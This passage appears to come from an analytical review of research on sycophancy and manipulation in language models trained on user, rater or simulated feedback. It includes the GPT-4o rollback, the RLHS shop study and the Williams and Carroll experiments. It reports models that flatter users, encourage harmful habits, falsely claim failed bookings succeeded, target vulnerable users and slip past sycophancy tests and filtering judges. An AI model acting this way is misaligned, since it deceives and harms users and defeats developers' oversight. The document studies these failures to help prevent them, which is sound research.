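
The share rises if M₁ is larger than M₀ and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, β is 1, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 point and every correcting answer 0. M₁ is then 2.72 and M₀ is 1, so training raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 40%. If β is 0.5, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, the share rises to 65%. But if the reference model is confident in the correct answer and agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward with β at 1 raises the share to just 2.7%, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

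Training can make a model agree more often even when agreeing answers earn a lower average reward than correcting ones. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 because they are clumsy, and the tenth scores 4 because it is charming. Their average is −0.5, below the 0 for correcting answers. With a very strong penalty for moving away from the original model (β = 10), training slightly reduces the share of agreeing answers, from 20% to 19%. At β = 1, it raises the share to 59%, because the model learns to give the charming answers more often. A developer who checks only the average reward, or tests only after light training, would miss this increase.

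Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters' choices. The relevant comparisons are between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward between the two equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, so near-unanimous choices count heavily. For example, 60% of raters might choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, while 99% choose the correction in the tenth. Agreement then wins 54% of all choices, but the average reward slightly favours correction. A record of comparisons can therefore discourage sycophancy even if raters usually have a mild preference for agreement, as long as it includes cases where almost everyone chooses the correction.

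Real reward models score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. The researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief (such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained by full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than before training.

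The same mathematics gives a remedy that needs no new contact with people. The developer subtracts a penalty of β · log(M₁ / M₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. In the first example the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to ordinary training that prevents an increase in sycophancy, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that can recognise agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false, which is feasible for trivia but much harder when someone describes an argument with their sister.

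### When the person who asked is the judge

Raters who prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake may think it is kinder to the user, or they may share the mistake and believe the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

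Sycophancy may depend on whether people rate replies to their own messages, rather than on whether their feedback is recorded or live. PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages, as do people who click a thumbs-up button in a chat. A hired rater who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to take the stranger's side, whether the developer collects the rating before or during training. Developers could test this conjecture cheaply by having a second group of people rate the replies in PRISM and training another model on those ratings.

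### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved feedback from current users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

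The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results:

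- Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored test questions, generally looked good. None of those that decided a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

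The company sided with the users and released the update. After two days of monitoring, it was convinced by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would change its release checks by adding tests for sycophancy, treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

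This is good evidence against the idea that contact with real users is enough to correct flattery. Live ratings probably helped cause the problem, and a live test failed to catch it. It is weaker evidence that live approval was the main cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. People also helped uncover the problem. Expert testers noticed it before the release, and OpenAI's monitoring afterwards included user feedback. The difference was in how the company used people's reactions. A thumbs-up went into a reward or an average, while a tester could say something felt wrong without having to prefer another answer.

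Ratings from another company's users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had left feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. They flagged those that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the model most often encouraged false beliefs by validating what the user already thought. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so a developer who looked only at average approval would hardly notice them.

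### Whether simulated judges like flattery too

Replacing people with a model would not have removed the reward for sycophancy in PRISM-X. Each extra point of sycophancy multiplied the odds that a real participant would rank an assistant first by 1.18, and Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect when GPT-4o simulated the participants. The two groups differed only in their response to relationship-seeking, where an extra point multiplied the odds by 1.12 for people but by about 0.96 for simulated participants who had held their own conversations. Another simulator might rank assistants differently. GPT-4o is also the model that OpenAI had to roll back, though not necessarily in the same version.

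Reward models also seem to share the human preference to some extent, based on the 30–40% of prompts in Shapira and colleagues' test. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model that developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

Training with simulated users would also give an assistant few chances to learn to resist a relationship that builds up over time. When the users were real people, the user and the assistant encouraged each other. An extra point of relationship-seeking from the user predicted 0.14 points more in the assistant's next reply, and an extra point from the assistant predicted 0.07 points more in the user's next message. When GPT-4o played the user, the assistant became slightly less friendly after a friendly message, and its own friendliness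 had no significant effect on the simulated user.

One advantage of model judges over users is that a developer can write a rule against flattery and instruct the judge to apply it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules. But someone has to notice a kind of flattery before they can write a rule against it. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but the company had no pre-release test to enforce them.

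### Judging before the outcome is known

Recorded, live and simulated feedback can all reward flattery, so the source alone doesn't explain it. All the ratings described so far were given before anyone knew whether the answer had helped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this timing is the underlying problem. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, partly from what the assistant has just said, so the assistant can raise its rating by making those results sound better than they will be.

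Their solution is to show the judge an outcome before asking for a rating. They built a simulated shop in which a customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products and the customer can't. The customer asks questions and either buys one or leaves. A judge then rates the service, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The real value of the purchase is

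- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the judge and the outside world. As training with immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. No person had rated anything, so a human weakness for good news can't explain this. The judge didn't have access to the truth when it gave its rating. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together.

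For this to work, the simulated outcome has to be independent of the assistant's claims, but it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Even if the simulator sometimes gets a product's features wrong, the assistant gains nothing by lying about them.

Liang and colleagues then tested both assistants with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned the assistant and made a choice. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

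| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Users gave the assistants almost identical ratings before seeing the outcome, so an ordinary user test, like the A/B tests of GPT-4o, would have given no reason to prefer the honest one. Training entirely in simulation still helped real people here, probably because the simulator only had to check whether a product had a feature and didn't need to predict anyone's taste.

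The failure in this experiment was lying about products, which is feedback gaming but not quite flattery. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Both changes are in the expected direction but small. Hindsight ratings work well against false claims that events later expose, but the evidence that they reduce flattery is much weaker.

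### Advice that people like and may regret

Flattery is harder to expose because it often harms things that the user doesn't observe. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writers of 2,000 posts were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts.

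They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Across the experiments, participants often described sycophantic assistants as objective or fair.

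So a developer who trained on these participants' ratings would reward the assistant that made them less willing to make up with a friend. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This may explain both effects, since people enjoy hearing only their own side and nothing in the conversation shows them what is missing. The size of the effects is uncertain because the endorsing assistant was compared with one that disapproved, so some of the difference could come from people disliking criticism.

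Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral assistant for comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, often ones where they were considering doing something unwise.

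Participants with the sycophantic assistant continued to find it more helpful and more understanding than the others did theirs, and their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. If people only needed time to see through flattery, these ratings should have fallen. By the end, participants were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with others, and they didn't differ significantly in how they saw themselves compared with the average person.

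OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a user can be satisfied with an assistant for weeks while it makes other people seem less understanding, and a survey about the assistant wouldn't detect that effect.

But the trial doesn't refute the idea that people judge too soon, because participants rated each conversation just after it ended. Nobody asked them in the third week whether the advice from the first had been good. In Liang and colleagues' shop, ratings fell because buyers learned a specific fact about their purchase, whereas someone who has decided not to apologise may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship.

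People do seem to change their minds when they get such information. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed years of chats donated by 52 people and gave each person a report on how often they had asked an AI to make personal judgements or decisions for them. Participants had underestimated how often they did this. Many were unhappy with what they learned and said they intended to do it less, though each request had presumably seemed reasonable when they made it.

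### What fresh contact corrects and what it repeats

New judgements from real people can correct habits that people notice and dislike, such as praise they find ridiculous. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, whose flattery many people found excessive within days. New contact with people can also reveal flattery that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's expert testers almost did.

Newer feedback can't correct flattery that people enjoy. PRISM-X participants still rewarded sycophancy in 2025, so replacing the 2023 ratings with theirs would probably have taught a model to flatter too. The preference also persists after people try the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by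 chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

That last answer suggests that the question users are asked matters as much as the model's contact with them. Users comparing the same conversations can choose one model when asked "Which would you like to continue talking to?" and another when asked "Which gave you the most useful advice?" A thumbs-up button doesn't specify which question the user is answering, so training rewards comfort and usefulness as if they were the same.

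A developer who keeps users out of training therefore loses little protection against sycophancy, as long as someone still checks for it. Penalties for agreement, rules for model judges and simulated hindsight all work without live users, although researchers have tested them mainly on facts and purchases. To judge personal advice, a developer still has to ask people later whether they are glad they took it.

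## Whether removing live people removes the incentive to manipulate them

A model can earn a good rating through flattery or, more seriously, by lying about what it has done or talking someone into a decision that puts them in a better mood. The causal argument for keeping live reactions out of training is correct that a model gains nothing by changing real people if they don't supply its reward. But something else then has to supply the reward, and the model may learn to mislead that instead.

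*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of getting undeserved approval. Feedback tampering changes the person in a deep or lasting way, for instance by altering their values. Feedback gaming exploits a flaw in how the person already judges. A model can't permanently change a simulated user that starts afresh in every conversation, but it can still exploit flaws in how that user judges.

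### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what happens if a company keeps retraining a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their test conversations. They then repeated this cycle:

1. The current model replies to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 different openings in advance.
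2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs.

The conversations had one or two turns and covered four settings.

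| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
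| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The good mood that followed trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks about a political issue | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and praised the plan. Training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also made them significantly more harmful.

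The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, because any customer who can't see that the booking failed will probably be happier to hear that it worked, at least until they arrive at the hotel and learn otherwise.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In therapy, many real people would prefer honest support to encouragement of a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of their simulated users "gameable". These users rewarded harmful approval, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. Each user had a profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep in memory, and the profiles of gameable users included hints that they were easily led. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the rest appropriately.

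A small example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose honest advice earns 8 points from most users but 3 from gameable ones, while encouragement earns 2 and 9. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

- honest advice for everyone: 7.90
- encouragement for everyone: 2.14
- encouragement for gameable users only: 8.02

Treating the two groups differently earns the most points. It beats honesty by only 0.12 points on average, which a developer could easily miss, but that average comes from a six-point gain with each gameable user.

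If the model's input doesn't settle which kind of user it has, encouragement earns more reward on average in this example once the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 50%. When half of all users are gameable, a slight hint that the user is one of them is enough. When 2% are, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. Having few gameable users therefore gives some protection, but only if the clues are weak.

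The model can also identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In one experiment, gameable users' profiles mentioned red belongings and other users' profiles mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the users with red belongings, and learned this faster than when profiles described gameable users as easily led. In another version, the model started with identical information about every user, so it could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

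In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll warned that any memory of particular users lets a model exploit their weaknesses. Deleting that memory would help with short requests, but the last experiment suggests that a model can recover much of the information within a conversation.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether the model rates a poem or an argument more favorably when the user likes it or wrote it. The scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

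The behaviour carried over to topics left out of training and sometimes to other settings, so it didn't come from memorising a few harmful replies. For example, a model trained on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. The problem didn't show up in the tests because they didn't include the kinds of user and situation that triggered it.

The researchers then added safety data, human preferences for harmless answers, to each cycle. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

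They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to discard harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in some settings, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. In booking and advice, the judge missed subtler manipulation.

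The booking judge had access to the failed tool calls and an explicit warning that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking. When one user wanted film festival tickets, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive in place and the next kind may be harder to detect.

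### What carries over to real people

No real person took part in any of this training, so keeping real people away could not have prevented the manipulation. Keeping them away did spare them the model's advice during training. Williams and colleagues gave ethical problems, as well as cost, as reasons for not using real users. But a chatbot trained this way would still have the same habits when a company released it to real people.

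Making simulated users more realistic can bring back the incentive to manipulate that they were meant to remove. In the advice setting, a language model estimated how likely the user was to follow the advice, and the user's choice then affected later ratings. This made the simulation more complete, because real people act on advice, but it also rewarded the assistant for influencing what users did. The assistant gets no such reward when a judge scores each reply separately. Developers want simulated users whose moods and opinions respond to what an assistant says, and an assistant trained with them can practise changing those moods and opinions.

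The next question is whether skills practised on simulated people work on real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing messages. The characters couldn't see the facts behind the messages, so they had no direct way to check for false claims.

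Training improved the models' win rates with this audience by a few percentage points. It also increased most of the harmful behaviours measured, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These behaviours usually started from a low level. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training method. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

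El and Zou then showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%). By contrast, people liked the writing assistant that Suh and colleagues trained on an instructed simulator no better than the untrained one.

The sales result shows that a model can learn to persuade people without practising on them. It doesn't show that the model learned to deceive them successfully, because the researchers didn't test whether people preferred the misleading pitches. Fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing.

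### The objection that the users were built to be fooled

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward bad behaviour, so it may seem unsurprising that the model learned to behave that way. They accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't fail every time and trying something harmful doesn't reliably improve people's mood. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result also means that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones.

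The researchers give several reasons to expect such a minority. People like having their views confirmed, rate answers before the harm appears, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. The researchers also cite a separate study, which found that RLHF taught models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions.

I think the reply shows that the danger is real, but not how large it is. The gameable users in the experiment rewarded harm consistently, and clues in their profiles or messages usually identified them. Real users are less consistent, which would slow the learning, but a large company has far more data to learn from. If 2% of 100 million users were gameable, that would be two million people.

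Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real ratings of Claude supports part of the reply. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of what the model told them. They gave one far less often when they had acted on the model's words against their own values, in many cases because they already regretted it. So real users do reward being misled unless they notice it. The ratings applied to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more honest ones.

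The experiment also doesn't show whether simulated users make gaming more or less likely than live ones would, because it had no live group for comparison. Live feedback can be gamed too, as Cursor found when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. Some tricks that work on a simulator, such as exploiting its preference for the first answer in a list, may have little effect on people. The more worrying tricks exploit a weakness that people and simulators share, and the clearest example is missing information.

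### Approval in a closed loop

Training with a simulated user can also go wrong when there is no reward to game. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied repeated rounds of a method like the one Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' follow-up messages. In each round, the model learns to answer as it would have with the feedback in its input. The updated model then sets the target for the next round, so small changes can build up.

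Researchers trained Qwen3 14B on only 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A smaller model played an approving user, with instructions to accept refusals and not to encourage compliance. Before training, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% of the 440 unsafe requests in a separate test. Afterwards, it complied with up to 55% if the user had commented on its answers, and up to 64% if the user had given general advice before it answered.

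Compliance rose even without a simulated user, reaching as much as 97% when the feedback was always the single word "Excellent". A remark about liking owls also raised compliance, but an instruction not to help did not. As a first hypothesis, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated training amplifies the change.

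The result shows that a closed training loop can wear away safety training even if the first answers are safe and the feedback is friendly. The model still did well on maths and instruction-following tests, so those would not have revealed the problem. Ordinary safety tests did reveal it, although they had not detected the targeted manipulation in the earlier experiment. A developer who runs safety tests between rounds could therefore stop training before the damage gets far.

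This isn't evidence of manipulation, because the model was not maximising anyone's approval and didn't learn to influence the user. The reported figures are also close to a worst case. After excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense, the researchers selected the round of training with the highest harmfulness scores on held-out questions. Specially selected harmless requests caused the problem, but randomly chosen ones didn't.

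The experiment also did not test how real users' comments would have affected the model. Real users might have objected as the answers changed, or those who wanted harmful help might have been pleased. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response to the model and grew more so, whereas people's sycophancy rose only gently. Constant praise is therefore more likely from a careless simulator than from a varied group of people, but researchers would have to repeat the training with human comments to find out whether this difference matters.

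### Leaving the person's changes out of the reward

If removing people doesn't remove the incentive, a developer could keep them and change the model's reward instead. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes ignoring any reward that an action earns by changing a "delicate" part of the world, such as people's preferences or political beliefs. Delicate parts are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

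Let U(a, Z) be the reward for action a when the person is in state Z. Ordinary training uses U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the person's state after the action has affected them. A path-specific objective uses U(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is the state they would have been in if the system had taken a default action.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push them into a river. A robot that learns in the ordinary way pushes the person. The new objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot uses the short way. The objective removes the robot's reason to push someone, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to help them.

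A reward model fitted to old ratings is a simple version of the same idea, because it reflects people's preferences when they gave the ratings. A developer could instead predict how those preferences would have changed without the system's influence. In the paper's simulated news service, predicting preferences this way kept the reward up to date and added less than 15% to training time, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

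In that simulation, though, preferences were numbers the computer could read. With real people, the developer would have to estimate how someone would have felt after an answer they never received. Experiments can't generally measure this over several steps, so the developer would need to simulate the person, which would introduce errors.

The method could also prevent the model from learning about good kinds of influence. Someone may dislike hearing that they are wrong, then change their mind and be grateful. If the developer treats all beliefs as delicate, the model gets no credit for that gratitude. If factual beliefs are exempt, the model can again gain from lying about a booking. Somebody has to decide which changes count, which the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision.

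### Short horizons with human approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far into the future an action's rewards are counted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it looks useful for the future. The overseer considers the long term, so the model doesn't need to be rewarded for planning ahead.

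In the advice setting, this would remove the reward for encouraging someone to try something harmful because it might raise later ratings. An overseer would probably also mark the encouragement down. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training caused, even when the overseer couldn't detect it. Their three test settings included writing software and reviewing loan applications, but not conversations with users.

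A short horizon is much less useful when manipulation is rewarded immediately. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model earned a good rating in the same turn for approving of a gambling habit or falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. They also trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, though they attributed this to unstable training. MONA would help with the immediate lies only if the overseer had better information than the user, such as a record of the failed booking, and the overseer's approval counted for more than the user's rating.

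MONA limits value learning because the model can't learn from benefits its overseer fails to foresee. CollabLLM's assistant learned to ask questions because they led to better results later in the conversation. Under MONA, an overseer would have to recognise a question's value before the user had answered it. The overseer could easily do this for an obvious question, but might never approve an unusual approach that suits a particular person.

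### Later judgements and independent raters

Hindsight ratings, as in the simulated shop, remove the reward for lies that later events will expose, but they do little about false beliefs that the person never discovers, such as those among Claude's users.

Waiting also conflicts with MONA, because it lets later events affect the reward for an earlier answer. If the model keeps talking to the person, it has more time to influence the judgement. A developer could reduce this risk by using later judgements to check and train the overseers instead of using them to reward the model directly. Either way, if the developer asks people to judge career advice after six months, it will probably have replaced the model that gave the advice, and many people won't reply.

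Independent raters remove the user's personal stake and make it harder for a model to target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This advantage largely disappears if raters write their own prompts, because their messages reveal information about them.

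A preference model can also act as an independent judge. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to make a model undermine the user's judgement. Choosing replies this way didn't much change the share that did so. That is better than relying on users' own ratings, which favoured conversations with the potential to undermine their judgement, but it wouldn't correct a model that already tended to do this.

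Independent raters who can see the tool's records can spot a false claim about a booking more easily than the customer can. But they don't know the customer, so they are much less able to judge whether a blunt answer was what the customer wanted, or whether advice to leave a job suited the life of the person who asked. Giving raters the user's history would help, though it would reduce the user's privacy somewhat, and the developer would still need the user's own account of what they wanted.
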